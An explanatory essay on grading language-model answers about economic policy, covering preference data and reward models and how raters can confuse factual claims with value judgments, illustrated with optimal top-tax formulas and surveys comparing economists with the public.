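# Telling economic facts from value judgments when grading AI answers

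## Two ways to misjudge an answer about economic policy

Companies that develop language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train and test them using answers scored by a person or, increasingly, by another model. Scoring an answer to an arithmetic problem is fairly simple, because the answer is right or wrong. Scoring is harder when a user asks whether the government should cap rents, raise the minimum wage or tax imports, because any answer mixes beliefs about what the measure would do with views about who deserves help and what other people should give up for it. A grader who dislikes the answer may have found a mistake in it, or may simply want different things from economic policy. These two reasons look the same to an observer, and often feel the same to the grader.

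### How a grade reaches the model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the basic method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors as raters, people who score or compare a model's answers. For each prompt, a rater ranked four to nine answers. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. Records like these, which show which of two answers a rater preferred, are called preference data.

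From the preference data the team trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts these numbers until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible, on the assumption that

$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that a rater would choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. In the last step the researchers trained the language model itself to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. (Some other reward models learn from answers that somebody has marked true or false, instead of from preferences.)

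The formula has no term for the rater's reason. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, they collected not only rankings but also an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and a set of yes-or-no labels, including one for made-up facts, one for "expresses opinion" and one for "expresses moral judgment". But the reward model learned only from the rankings. The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time across all kinds of prompts, and the rankings don't show whether their disagreements were about truth, taste or morals.

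*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, warns that preference data are not ground truth the way labels in a mathematics dataset are. Raters work under time pressure, within a culture, and from instructions that may be ambiguous. Two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone.

Much grading now relies on written criteria instead of a person's overall impression. The criteria are set out in a scoring guide, which researchers usually call a rubric. A survey of the practice, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), separates guides that rate several dimensions on a scale from guides made up of yes-or-no items. The grader is now often a model too, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this as the dominant way of evaluating answers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the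 technical report on a Chinese model, the developers dropped the conventional reward model. For tasks where no program can check the result, they had the model itself grade attempts against scoring guides, and they needed only a small set of human annotations.

Fewer people now grade answers, but each human decision affects more grades, so a confused judgment can spread through the grading guide. If the guide's writer includes a criterion such as "the answer is economically sound", every grader, human or machine, has to guess whether it covers the facts, the recommendation or both. Keeping the guide fixed does not remove the guesswork. *Judging the Judges* reports that the choice of grading model affected the trained model even when the guide stayed the same.

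### Factual claims and value judgments

A factual claim is a statement about what is, was or would be the case, and evidence could show it to be false. A value judgment is a statement about what is good or fair, or what ought to be done. Economists call factual claims "positive" and value judgments "normative".

A factual claim can be false, disputed or hard to check. "Steel would be cheaper today without last year's tariff" is a factual claim, although nobody can observe what the price would have been. Much of what economists argue about has this form. A statement can also mention values and still be a factual claim. "Most people think it unfair to raise the price of water after a storm" is a factual claim about opinion, which a survey could refute, while saying that the price increase is unfair is a value judgment.

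The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers moved from statements about what "is" to statements about what "ought" to be without explaining the step. In 1891, John Neville Keynes, the father of John Maynard Keynes, applied this distinction systematically to economics. He separated the question of why borrowers pay interest, and what sets the rate, from the question of whether they ought to pay it. The British economist Robbins (1932) saw a "logical gulf" between the two kinds of question.

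Robbins also gave a practical reason for separating means from ends. Analysis can often settle disagreements about means, but he wrote that people who disagree about ends must either fight ("thy blood or mine") or live and let live. He imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They probably wouldn't agree on whether usury is moral, but all except perhaps Lenin might well agree on what happens when a state regulates the discount rate.

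Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, describes Robbins's value-free conception of economics as widely but not universally held, and Almeida (2016), in *The Moral and Political Dimension of Economics*, asks whether economics can be separated from politics. Graders can ignore most of this dispute. Values may well influence which questions economists study and which words they choose, but a particular sentence in an answer can still be false.

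### One answer and two objections

Suppose that a user asks whether the state should stop shops from charging more after a hurricane, and the model answers:

> Banning price rises after a hurricane keeps shops stocked and is fair to poor families, so the state should do it.

One rater thinks this is wrong about the shops. She reasons that if batteries and bottled water stay cheap, the first customers will take more than they need and the shelves will empty. *Jargon Alert*, a short explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, attributes to many economists the similar argument that higher prices in an emergency are painful but make people conserve scarce goods.

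A second rater does not dispute the part about the shelves. He believes shopkeepers have a right to set the price of their own goods, even in a storm, and that the state would wrong them by interfering. Both raters give the answer 2 out of 7. If they compare it with a rival answer that opposes the ban, both choose the rival, and their entries in the preference data are identical. But a good study of what happened to shops' stocks after past hurricanes might lead the first rater to change her grade, while it would give the second no reason to change his.

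### The two mistakes

One mistake is to mark a difference in values as a factual error. The second rater would make it if he ticked "inaccurate" because the recommendation offended him. Raters who know some economics can make it too, perhaps more easily, because they can put their disagreement in respectable economic terms. In Robbins's example of a wheat tariff, an economist may call the tariff uneconomical if the aim is to satisfy consumers as fully as possible. But if the country wants a secure food supply in case of war, making consumers poorer does not by itself make the tariff a mistake, because the country may have decided that security is worth the loss. The economist would have to show that the country could get the same security for less. A grader who marks "the tariff is worth what it costs us, for the sake of food in wartime" as false without showing this has judged the claim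 by his own priorities.

The opposite mistake is to excuse a factual error as an opinion. Suppose the model's answer in favour of the wheat tariff says "foreign farmers will pay all of it, so bread will cost no more". A conscientious rater may let this pass because tariffs are a political subject on which reasonable people differ. But who bears the cost of a tariff is a matter of fact, and prices before and after the tariff can be evidence against the claim. Adding "in my view" makes the error easier to overlook but doesn't correct it.

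Robbins complained of a similar mistake among his contemporaries. When an economist said that wages held above the market level cause unemployment, people accused him of hostility to the poor, as though he had stated a preference. Robbins was right that this is a factual claim, but he was far too sure of it, and economists have argued about the effect of minimum wages on jobs ever since. An uncertain factual claim is still a factual claim, so raters should check how well the answer's stated confidence matches the evidence. If they treat the claim as opinion, a model can give an unsupported figure without losing marks.

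Raters who mark values as errors teach a model to tell people with unpopular priorities that the facts are against them, while raters who excuse errors as opinions let false statements survive on political subjects. A simple instruction against either mistake tends to encourage the other. Raters told "never penalise a political opinion" will excuse more errors, and raters told "penalise whatever experts reject" will start marking down priorities that the experts don't share.

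### Why economics invites both

People who ask about economic policy usually want a verdict, which depends on both facts and values. Surveys of economists ask for verdicts too. Since 2011, the University of Chicago has regularly polled leading academic economists through the Clark Center panel, originally named IGM for Initiative on Global Markets. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes the members as senior faculty at the most elite research universities. They mark statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", say how confident they are and may add a short comment.

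Some of the statements are factual claims and some are verdicts, but panelists vote on both in the same way. One poll listed on the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page included the statement that more redistribution would be likely to limit the rise of populism, which evidence could bear on. The next statement was that governments should put more money into policies likely to limit populism, even if that meant higher debt or less spending elsewhere. To agree with it, a panelist needs a view about what such policies achieve and about what is worth giving up for them.

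Experts and the public also often reach opposite conclusions. The Economics Observatory found that 7% of experts with an opinion favoured a ban on "excessive" prices during a market shock, compared with 80% of the public, though the public figure rests on only about forty people. Legislators have tended to side with the public. Kominers and Dworczak (2025) note that laws against price gouging, meaning large price increases that people deem excessive or unfair, are common around the world. A rater with an economics degree and a rater without one may therefore be certain of opposite views before they read the hurricane answer.

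When experts agree on a policy, a grader can mistake their verdict for a fact. Econlib's *Economists' Views on Price Controls* takes a panel statement in favour of banning "unconscionably excessive" prices and predicts that the writer's best students would have answered "No" or "Hell, no" at the end of a course. That guess is probably accurate, and much of the economists' case does consist of factual claims about supply. But the panelists' own comments are more varied. When the Clark Center put the statement to its members, Eric Maskin made the factual claim that high prices in a shortage can stimulate supply. Darrell Duffie mentioned a theorem about the efficiency of competitive markets, then added that "morally there should be a limit to markups after a tragedy". Several others objected that nobody had defined "unconscionably excessive".

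An earlier Clark Center poll, *Price Gouging*, concerned a Connecticut bill against price gouging in severe weather. Of the 32 members who responded, 20 opposed the bill and three supported it. David Autor voted against it, arguing that prices are generally an efficient way to allocate scarce goods. Nancy Stokey also voted against it, commenting that state legislatures should attend to more important questions, which is a judgment about priorities. Angus Deaton strongly agreed with the bill, with a confidence of 9 out of 10, arguing that efficiency matters less than distribution in such short-lived conditions. A grader who took the majority vote as the correct answer would have marked Deaton wrong, even though his comment doesn't dispute anything Autor wrote about efficiency.

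## How a view on policy is built from facts and weights

A vote like Deaton's or Autor's, or a rater's grade, shows only the person's conclusion. To find out whether a disagreement is factual, a grader has to separate the factual beliefs behind a view from the value judgments. Taxes on high incomes are good practice because economists have a formula with a separate number for each part of the view.

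### The parts of a view on tax

In *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), the economist Stefanie Stantcheva models each person as if they could set the tax themselves. Each person combines a picture of the economy, which may be wrong, with a sense of what is fair.

A view on raising the top tax rate depends partly on beliefs about how people will behave. High earners might work less, move to another state or hide some of their income. The view also depends on beliefs about who gains and who loses, which depends on how unequal incomes are and whether a tax on the rich also hurts the people they employ. People also expect the government to waste some share of the revenue. These are all factual beliefs. The value judgment is in the welfare weights, which are how much someone thinks an extra dollar for one person counts compared with a dollar for another.

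Beliefs about the present tax system also affect policy views. Suppose two people both think the top rate should be 50%, but one believes it is now 60% and the other 35%. They will give opposite answers when asked whether the rich should pay more, although they want the same top rate. Stantcheva makes this point about people who misjudge how progressive the tax system already is. A grader who heard only "no, taxes on the rich are high enough" could easily attribute that answer to sympathy for the rich.

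### Where welfare weights come from

Economists usually set the average weight across the population at 1. If someone gives top earners a weight of 0.5, she judges a dollar for a top earner to be worth as much as fifty cents spread evenly over everybody, as Lockwood and Weinzierl explain in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (2016).

People arrive at their weights in different ways. A utilitarian gives less weight to the rich because an extra dollar does less for someone who already has plenty. In one common version, the weight is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar for someone with an income of $60,000 counts a third as much as a dollar for someone with an income of $20,000. A libertarian who thinks people are entitled to what they earn may give more weight to those who already pay a lot of tax. Someone who cares about merit gives more weight to people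 who worked for their money than to people who were lucky. The model also allows for a purely selfish voter, who gives himself all the weight.

The economist Arthur Okun used a thought experiment to get people to state their weights. The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment* reproduces the passage, which asks readers to imagine taxing rich families to fund transfers to poor ones. The money is carried in a leaky bucket, and some is lost because collecting it costs money and both groups may work less. Okun asks how much could leak before the reader would reject the plan, and says the answer "cannot be right or wrong". He would accept a leak of up to 60% himself. At that point, forty cents arrive for every dollar taken, so he values a dollar for a rich family about as much as forty cents for a poor one. How much the bucket actually leaks is a factual question.

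Weights also depend partly on facts. A person who rewards merit needs to know how top earners got their money, and if she learns that most of them inherited it, she may give them less weight without changing her principles. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs*, an article on benefit-cost analysis, makes a related distinction between two kinds of weights. Utility weights account for money doing less for people who have more of it. Equity weights add a special concern for the poor, and the article argues that analysts should leave that moral judgment to officials who answer to voters. The distinction is useful for grading, although it is hard to compare what a dollar does for two different people without making some value judgment. A rater should check "Most top earners inherited their wealth" like any other factual claim, even when an answer uses it to argue about what is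 fair.

### The top tax rate as a sum

Suppose the top income tax rate applies to income above $400,000, and people above this line earn $1.2 million on average. If nobody changes their behaviour, raising the rate by one percentage point costs the average top earner $8,000, which is 1% of the $800,000 above the line. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on three numbers.

The first, $g$, is the welfare weight on top earners. With $g = 0.5$, their loss of $8,000 counts as $4,000. With $g = 0$, it counts as nothing, so the best rate is the one that raises the most money.

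The second, $a$, describes the shape of the top of the income distribution. It is the average income of people above the line divided by the average amount by which they exceed it, here 1.2 million over 0.8 million, or 1.5. Kleven, Kreiner and colleagues (2023) give a figure of about 1.5 for the United States in *Micro vs Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*. A smaller $a$ means that a larger share of top earners' income lies above the line, so a higher rate raises more money for the same reduction in work.

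The third, $e$, is the response of earnings to tax. It is the percentage by which top earners' income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%. If the tax rate on that dollar falls from 50% to 45%, they keep 55 cents instead of 50, which is 10% more. With $e = 0.25$, their earnings rise by about 2.5%.

The best rate $\tau$, in the eyes of the person choosing it, is the one at which another point of tax would do as much harm as good. In the simplest case, Stantcheva's formula becomes

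$$\tau = \frac{1-g}{1-g+a\,e}$$

With $a = 1.5$, it gives these rates:

| Weight on top earners ($g$) | Response of earnings ($e$) | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 57% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |

Two rows give 57%, one for a person we'll call Ana ($g = 0.5$, $e = 0.25$) and one for a person we'll call Ben ($g = 0$, $e = 0.5$). Both are considering one more point of tax, which would take $8,000 from the average top earner.

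Ana expects that earner to respond by earning about $7,000 less. At a rate of 57% the government then loses $4,000 in tax, so only half of the $8,000 is left as new revenue. She counts the earner's own loss as $4,000 as well, and the two cancel out. (She doesn't add the $7,000 of lost earnings to the harm. Someone who was only just willing to do the last bit of work loses very little by giving it up.)

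Ben gives no weight to the earner's loss. But he expects a response twice as strong, with earnings falling by $14,000 and the tax on them by $8,000, which cancels all the revenue the increase was supposed to raise. He stops at 57% because he thinks a higher rate would raise no more money, while Ana stops there because she thinks taking more would be unfair to the people who pay.

### Why the verdict does not show the reason

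This is no accident of the numbers. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $1-g$ gives

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 + a\,e/(1-g)}$$

so for a given $a$ the rate depends only on the ratio of $e$ to $1-g$. Doubling the expected response has the same effect as halving $1-g$, and for any rate between zero and the one that raises the most money there is a whole range of combinations that produce it.

As raters, Ana and Ben would produce identical preference data, like the two raters of the hurricane answer, and only new evidence would separate them. If a convincing study showed that $e$ was 0.25, Ben would move to 73% and Ana would not change her answer. If it showed that $e$ was 0.5, Ana would drop to 40% and Ben would not change his. Two raters who want 73% and 57% may likewise differ over the economics of high earners or over how much to care about them, and the 16-point gap doesn't show which.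 In slides for a 2020 talk on *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva gave this as a reason to study how people reason as well as what they conclude, because a misperception can be corrected but a concern about fairness is not a lack of knowledge.

The same difficulty arises with actual tax law. Lockwood and Weinzierl quote a calculation for an American top rate of 42.5%. When $g$ is zero, that rate is best only if $e$ is as high as 0.9. When $e$ is 0.25, it is best only if $g$ is 0.72. They then used a more detailed version of the formula to work out which weights would justify actual tax rates. Assuming a response of 0.3, they found that American tax policy in 1990, 2000 and 2010 implied a weight above 0.6 on the top 1% of earners, where economists would normally assume a weight close to zero.

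The public may care more about high earners than economists suppose, voters or politicians may think high earners respond very strongly to tax, or the law may not reflect what the public wants. Lockwood and Weinzierl concluded that the available data could not settle the matter. *Who Should Get Money? (2024)* elicits the weights more directly, from members of the public. The weights it reports are more progressive than those implied by the American tax and transfer system, which is evidence against inferring the public's values from the law.

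Even well-informed people can disagree about $e$. According to Kleven and colleagues, studies of tax reforms typically find a response of about 0.2, while models of the whole economy typically give 1 or more. With no weight on top earners, the best rate then ranges from nearly 80% down to 40%, which they consider too wide a range to be of much use to policymakers. They studied a 2009 Danish reform that cut the top marginal rate by about 11 points. The response was about 0.5 among people who changed jobs afterwards and zero among those who stayed. Their explanation is that salaried workers often collect the reward for extra effort only when they win a promotion or move to another employer, so a study of the first few years misses most of the effect. They put the long-run figure at about 0.5. *Substitution and Income Effects of Labor Income Taxation* gives 0.3 to 0.45 for high earners, depending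 on whether the figure includes people's reaction to being richer or poorer.

A careful answer might therefore use either Ana's 0.25 or Ben's 0.5. A rater shouldn't mark either figure wrong, but could fairly mark down an answer that presented one of them as settled.

The reason earnings respond to tax also matters. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, in *Optimal Taxation of Top Incomes* (2014), distinguish between working less, avoiding tax and bargaining less hard over pay. When an executive stops pushing for a bigger bonus because tax would take most of it, the money stays with shareholders or other employees, so society as a whole loses nothing. Stantcheva's full formula therefore adds $a$ times the bargaining part of the response to the top of the fraction. If 0.2 of Ben's 0.5 is bargaining, his best rate rises from 57% to 74%. Someone who believes in trickle-down would lower the rate instead,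 because they think top earners create benefits for others beyond what they are paid for, and that taxing them destroys some of those benefits. The views on bargaining and trickle-down are both beliefs about facts, although they can sound like declarations of loyalty in a political argument.

### Expected waste is a belief about facts

Distrust of government can include factual claims, even though people talk about it as part of who they are and it tends to go with a party. For example, "the government will waste most of this money" is a prediction that auditors could show to be false. In Stantcheva's surveys, views of government were among the strongest predictors of support for taxes.

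Waste replaces $g$ in the formula with $g/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the share of revenue that is not wasted. (Stantcheva's text defines $\gamma$ as the share lost, but the formula matches her own explanation of it only if $\gamma$ is the share left.) If Ana expects no waste, her best rate is 57%. If she expects the government to waste a fifth of the revenue, it is 50%. If she expects it to waste half, her best rate is zero, because a dollar taken from a top earner then does fifty cents' worth of good for everyone else, the same value she places on leaving it with the top earner. Somebody with $g = 0$ and the same $e$ stays at 73% in all three cases, because if a top earner's dollar counts for nothing, even a badly run programme is an improvement as long as some of the money gets through.

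Beliefs as pessimistic as Ana's last one are common. Gallup's *Americans Say Federal Gov't Wastes Over Half of Every Dollar* (2011) reports that Americans, on average, thought the federal government wasted 38 cents of every dollar in 1986 and 51 cents in 2011. A 2025 survey described in the Cato Institute's *Americans Say Federal Govt Wastes 59 Cents* put the average estimate higher still. Strictly, the formula needs the share of the next dollar that would be wasted, which may differ from the average share. Someone with Ana's weights and the average American's 2011 estimate would have wanted no top tax, and might have sounded much less compassionate than they were.

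These beliefs also shift in ways that deep values probably don't. The Colorado Independent's *Americans think federal government wastes more than half of tax revenues* (2011) notes that Republicans saw more waste than Democrats that year, under Barack Obama, but less in 2001, under George W. Bush. People's sense of fairness is unlikely to have reversed when the presidency changed parties, though their expectations of the people spending the money may well have. Some respondents may also just use the question to express dislike of the other party. More recently, the share of Americans calling the government wasteful rose from 61% to 75% in one year, according to WTOP's *Majority of Americans believe government is more wasteful compared to last year* (2026).

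The word "waste" can itself carry a value judgment. When Third Way's *Nationwide Waste in Government Poll* (2026) asked voters what "government waste" brought to mind, "unnecessary spending" came first, ahead of mismanagement and fraud. Losses to fraud are, at least in principle, a factual matter. But calling a programme unnecessary is partly a judgment about its purpose, and a person who opposes foreign aid may count every dollar of it as waste, however efficiently it is delivered. "Half the budget is wasted" is therefore a mixed claim. It reads as factual, but what counts as waste depends on a value judgment. A rater has to work out what the answer means by the word before checking the number.

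Some people object to government on principle, and one way to recognise such an objection is to imagine an audit showing that 95 cents of every tax dollar go where they should. Someone who would then drop her opposition to the tax was relying on a factual belief about waste, while someone who objects on principle would still say that the state has no right to the money, however little is wasted.

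### Paying to avoid the worst case

The tax formula leaves out risk, but many policy questions depend on it. Suppose a large bank is about to fail, and rescuing it would cost taxpayers $30 billion. Without a rescue, there is a 90% chance that nothing much happens and a 10% chance of a crisis costing $200 billion. Two people, Carla and Tom, accept these figures and agree that the rescue would work and would not make other banks careless.

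Tom multiplies 10% by $200 billion, gets an average loss of $20 billion, and opposes paying $30 billion for a rescue to avoid it. Carla supports the rescue and would pay up to $40 billion. She prefers a certain, bearable loss to even a small chance of a disastrous one, and in effect counts each dollar lost in a crisis as two. They can't settle who is right with research on banking, because they don't disagree about banking. Their attitudes to risk work like welfare weights, but apply to good and bad outcomes instead of to rich and poor people.

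As with the tax, you can't tell from the verdict alone why someone reached it. If Tom came to think the chance of a crisis was 20%, the average loss he expects would rise to $40 billion and he would vote with Carla, even though he was no more cautious than before.

Suppose a model answers, "the rescue costs more than the expected damage, so it would be irrational". The arithmetic is correct, but calling the rescue irrational assumes Tom's attitude to risk and presents it as a conclusion of economics. A rater who agrees with Tom may not notice this value judgment. If Carla defends her caution by saying that a crisis would leave people out of work for years, she is making a factual claim about damage that the $200 billion may already include. If so, she has counted the same harm twice, and a rater can mark that as an error regardless of anyone's attitude to risk.

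## How much of the gap between economists and the public is factual

We specified Ana's and Ben's beliefs and welfare weights, but researchers have to infer real people's from surveys. Surveys that compare economists with the public are especially useful to graders, because a rater may well be a member of the public, while the answer key (whatever the grader treats as correct) often comes from economists.

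No study has divided the whole gap into a factual part and a value part, and the balance varies by topic. Economists and the public disagree mainly about facts when the question is whether new housing lowers rents. Much of their disagreement over carbon taxes seems to come from an unstated assumption economists make about government, which many other people doubt. Fairness matters more in disputes about taxing the rich, although the best evidence on this compares Democrats with Republicans rather than economists with the public.

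### Nineteen statements, 35 points apart

In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) compared responses to 19 statements about economic policy from the Clark Center panel, which then had 41 members, and from a telephone survey of about 1,000 American households per wave. The share who agreed differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average, and the gaps on single statements ranged from 5 to 70 points.

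| Statement (shortened) | Public agreeing | Economists agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| A fuel tax is a less expensive way to cut CO2 than car standards | 23% | 93% |
| The US economy can be sustainable without cuts to Medicare and Medicaid or higher taxes on households below $250,000 | 68% | 0% |
| "Buy American" rules do a lot for manufacturing jobs | 76% | 11% |
| Americans are better off on average with the NAFTA trade agreement | 46% | 95% |
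| Very few investors can predict daily moves in a share price | 55% | 100% |
| A top tax rate one point higher would raise more revenue | 66% | 97% |
| School vouchers would make most students better off | 56% | 51% |

Most of the 19 statements are factual claims, and none says that a policy is fair or ought to be adopted. A few are mixed, such as the claim that the benefits of the bank bailouts outweighed the costs, because people first have to decide what counts as a benefit. But economists and the public were also 45 points apart on whether investors can predict share prices, which has nothing to do with anyone's sense of justice. At face value, most of the gap is factual, but Sapienza and Zingales doubted that the economists simply knew more, and they tested other explanations.

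Some of the gap may come from wording. Sapienza and Zingales simplified the statements for the public, and their online appendix, *Economic Experts vs. Average Americans*, has both versions. The economists considered ending the tax deduction for mortgage interest if tax rates fell to compensate and no income group paid more. The public's version left out those conditions, which makes the reform sound like a tax rise. 36% of the public agreed that it would improve people's financial decisions, against 89% of the economists. On climate, the economists considered a tax on the carbon in all fuels, while the public considered a tax on gasoline, which doesn't cover the coal that power stations burn.

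Political differences explain a little more of the gap. The panel leaned further left than the public on economic questions, and trusted both the government and markets more. When Sapienza and Zingales limited the public sample to Democrats with at least moderate trust in markets, whose political answers resembled the panel's, the average gap fell from 35 points to 30. It fell much further on whether President Obama's 2009 stimulus had reduced unemployment. In this smaller group, 74% agreed that it had, compared with 46% of the whole public and 92% of the economists. On the fuel tax, the gap fell only from 70 points to 62.

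The two groups also tended to differ most on questions where the economists agreed most with one another. One would expect this if the economists knew something the public didn't, because research that settles a question leads experts to agree without changing other people's views. Sapienza and Zingales tested this explanation directly.

### Telling people what the experts think

In a separate wave of the survey, interviewers began three of the questions with the words "Nearly all economic experts agree that". Agreement that a fuel tax is the cheaper way to cut emissions rose from 23% to 26%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Agreement that NAFTA had been good for Americans rose from 46% to 51%. Agreement with the experts on share prices fell from 55% to 43%.

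The test rules out the idea that people would adopt the economists' answer if they only heard it. A lack of knowledge could still explain some of the gap, although Sapienza and Zingales took the result as evidence against that. The interviewers told people what economists concluded but not why, and someone who distrusts experts can reject their view and remain mistaken. For example, people who thought investors can predict share prices didn't follow the experts, and different values can hardly explain that. A rater who is unmoved by expert opinion may likewise still be wrong about the facts.

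### Car prices and the missing rebate

Sapienza and Zingales next tested whether people prefer fuel-economy standards to a fuel tax because they think carmakers will absorb the cost of meeting the standards. When asked what standards would do to car prices, 70% said prices would rise. Sapienza and Zingales concluded that people understand the choice between higher fuel prices and higher car prices and "just prefer the latter".

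But the original statement was a factual claim about which method is less expensive. Someone can know that standards add $1,000 to the price of a car without knowing whether a tax would achieve the same cut in emissions for $500 or $2,000. When Sapienza and Zingales describe the 23% as the share with a "preference" for the tax, they treat a reply about costs as a reply about what people want, and a grader could easily do the same.

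Suppose a fuel tax takes $300 a year from a driver. Economists don't normally count the $300 as a cost to society, because the government can return it by lowering other taxes. They count what people give up to burn less fuel, such as trips they no longer make. A driver who doesn't expect to get the $300 back will count all of it as a cost. The economist and the driver can both calculate correctly and still disagree about which policy is cheaper.

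So the interviewers asked people who favoured standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to offset the fuel tax by cutting their other taxes. Only 17% said yes. When asked why not, 51% said they didn't trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they didn't trust experts. Most of them, then, had probably not overlooked the possibility of a rebate but doubted they would get one. People sometimes invent reasons for a view after the fact, but the rest of the survey also suggests that trust mattered. Members of the public who trusted the government more were more likely to agree with the statement about the fuel tax, while the economists' answers showed no such pattern.

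Whether a government will keep its promise is a factual matter, like the expected waste in the tax formula, so much of the disagreement over carbon taxes may be factual. But it concerns how politicians behave, and an economist's training may be little help with that.

### Two statements about the stimulus

Sapienza and Zingales also compared replies to two statements about the 2009 stimulus. The first was that unemployment at the end of 2010 was lower than it would have been without the stimulus, and the second was that the benefits of the stimulus would outweigh its costs.

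| Statement | Public agreeing | Economists agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus lowered unemployment | 46% | 92% |
| The benefits of the stimulus will outweigh its costs | 43% | 53% |

The economists treated these as different questions. Nearly all thought the stimulus had lowered unemployment, but a third were uncertain or had no opinion about whether it was worth the money. The public responded to both statements in almost the same way. The survey's two statements about the government's rescue of General Motors and Chrysler produced a similar result. Among economists, 85% agreed that the rescue had lowered unemployment and 58% that it was worth the cost, compared with 55% and 52% of the public.

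Sapienza and Zingales suggest that economists read such statements literally, while other people read them substantively. Read literally, the first statement is true if $800 billion of stimulus created a single extra job. Few people care about that, so a substantive reader answers what seems to be the underlying question, whether the stimulus was a good idea. The economists on the panel also reply under their own names, where colleagues can see their answers, and may treat each statement more as an exam question than as a request for advice.

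Given this comparison, the 46-point gap on unemployment can't be treated as a plain measure of what the public doesn't know, because some people who disagreed may have meant that the stimulus wasn't worth it. The comparison doesn't show that they did, since they may have judged everything about the stimulus by their opinion of the president who signed it. The Democrats with moderate trust in markets also answered the two statements almost identically (74% and 72%), which fits either explanation. Sapienza and Zingales say it is a hypothesis that economists and the public read the statements differently.

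Raters can make the same mistake. If a model writes that the stimulus lowered unemployment, a substantive reader may mark the sentence false because she thinks the government wasted the money, even if she agrees that the stimulus lowered unemployment.

Averages cause a similar problem. Suppose a trade agreement gives one person $2,000 and costs nine others $100 each. The ten people gain $110 on average, although nine of them lose money. When Sapienza and Zingales asked people why they thought NAFTA had made the average citizen worse off, 20% answered that they were personally worse off. The gaps between economists and the public were somewhat larger on statements explicitly about an average effect, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so this problem can explain only some of the replies.

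Sapienza and Zingales conclude that the gap comes more from how people interpret the questions and which assumptions they accept than from what economists know. The tests on carbon taxes and the stimulus show that hidden assumptions and different readings affect people's answers, but the evidence that these matter more than knowledge is weaker. The tests don't explain why three quarters of the public think "Buy American" rules do a lot for manufacturing jobs, or why nearly half don't agree that daily share prices are hard to predict.

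### Ten later statements

About a decade later, Hans Sievertsen, Johnny Runge and Sarah Smith repeated the exercise for the Economics Observatory, using ten statements the Clark Center panel had recently considered. This time the public saw the same wording as the economists. Among people who gave an opinion, the average gap was 25 points. The largest gap, 73 points, was on the ban on "excessive" prices discussed earlier, which the public supported far more than the economists did.

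The public sample was only 100 people from an online panel, and fewer than half gave an opinion on a typical statement, so the small gaps in particular could easily be due to chance. Most people in the sample were also under 45, while the economists' average age was 61.

Still, the two statements that most clearly recommended something produced almost no gap between economists and the public. Of those with an opinion, 70% of economists and 65% of the public wanted more regulation of Twitter, and 100% and 95% thought that securing supplies of semiconductors should be a key aim of national policy. On the factual claim that dominant companies' use of their market power was a significant cause of inflation, 12% of economists and 66% of the public agreed. On the prediction that artificial intelligence would substantially raise income growth, 96% of economists and 51% of the public agreed. If the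 gap were mostly about values, one would expect economists and the public to differ more on the recommendations than on the factual claim and the prediction.

About a third of the public rated their own knowledge of economics at seven or more out of ten. On average, they differed from the economists by the same 25 points. Either their knowledge wasn't relevant to these statements, or they overrated it.

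### Why Democrats and Republicans disagree about taxing the rich

Stantcheva could separate beliefs from values more finely because she asked people about each part of their reasoning. In early 2019 she surveyed about 2,800 Americans on income tax and 2,400 on the estate tax, which applies to large inheritances. She mainly compared Republicans with Democrats, so her results don't measure how far economists differ from the public, but they do show which parts of people's reasoning about taxes divide them most.

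She first measured how much less Republicans than Democrats supported progressive income taxes and government action against inequality. Then she calculated how much of this difference went together with differences in each belief or attitude:

| Belief or attitude more common among Republicans | Share of the party gap in views on income tax |
|---|---|
| Low trust in government | 23% |
| Inequality is not a serious problem | 21% |
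| High earners are entitled to keep their income | 21% |
| Tax cuts at the top benefit everyone | 8% |
| Higher taxes hurt the economy | 7% |
| Unexplained | 18% |

Stantcheva concludes that values and views of government divide the parties more than beliefs about economic damage do. The pattern was similar for the estate tax, where the belief that taxes hurt the economy accounted for 4% of the partisan gap and the view that it is unfair to tax parents who pass on wealth accounted for 27%.

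Of the first three rows of the table, only the third, on what high earners are entitled to, is clearly a value judgment, so their combined 65% of the gap can't all be called a difference in values. Trust in government includes predictions about what officials will do with the money. Whether people consider inequality a serious problem, as Stantcheva measures it, also depends partly on how unequal they think incomes are. About 15% of the gap is clearly factual, 21% clearly concerns values, and 44% is a mixture of the two. These figures are based on correlations, so people may have picked up both their beliefs and their views on taxes from their party.

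To get better evidence of cause and effect, Stantcheva showed randomly chosen people one of three short videos. The "Efficiency" video explained how higher taxes might lead people to work less, hide income or move to another state. The "Redistribution" video gave figures on income distribution and explained how taxes could reduce inequality. The "Economist" video combined the two and described the choice as a balance.

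People who watched the Efficiency video became more likely to think that taxes on high incomes hurt the economy, but their support for those taxes did not detectably change. The Redistribution video raised support by about 23% of the gap between the parties. The Economist video raised it by about 18%, even though its viewers also heard about the economic costs. For most people, then, correcting a belief about economic damage might do little to change their view on taxing the rich.

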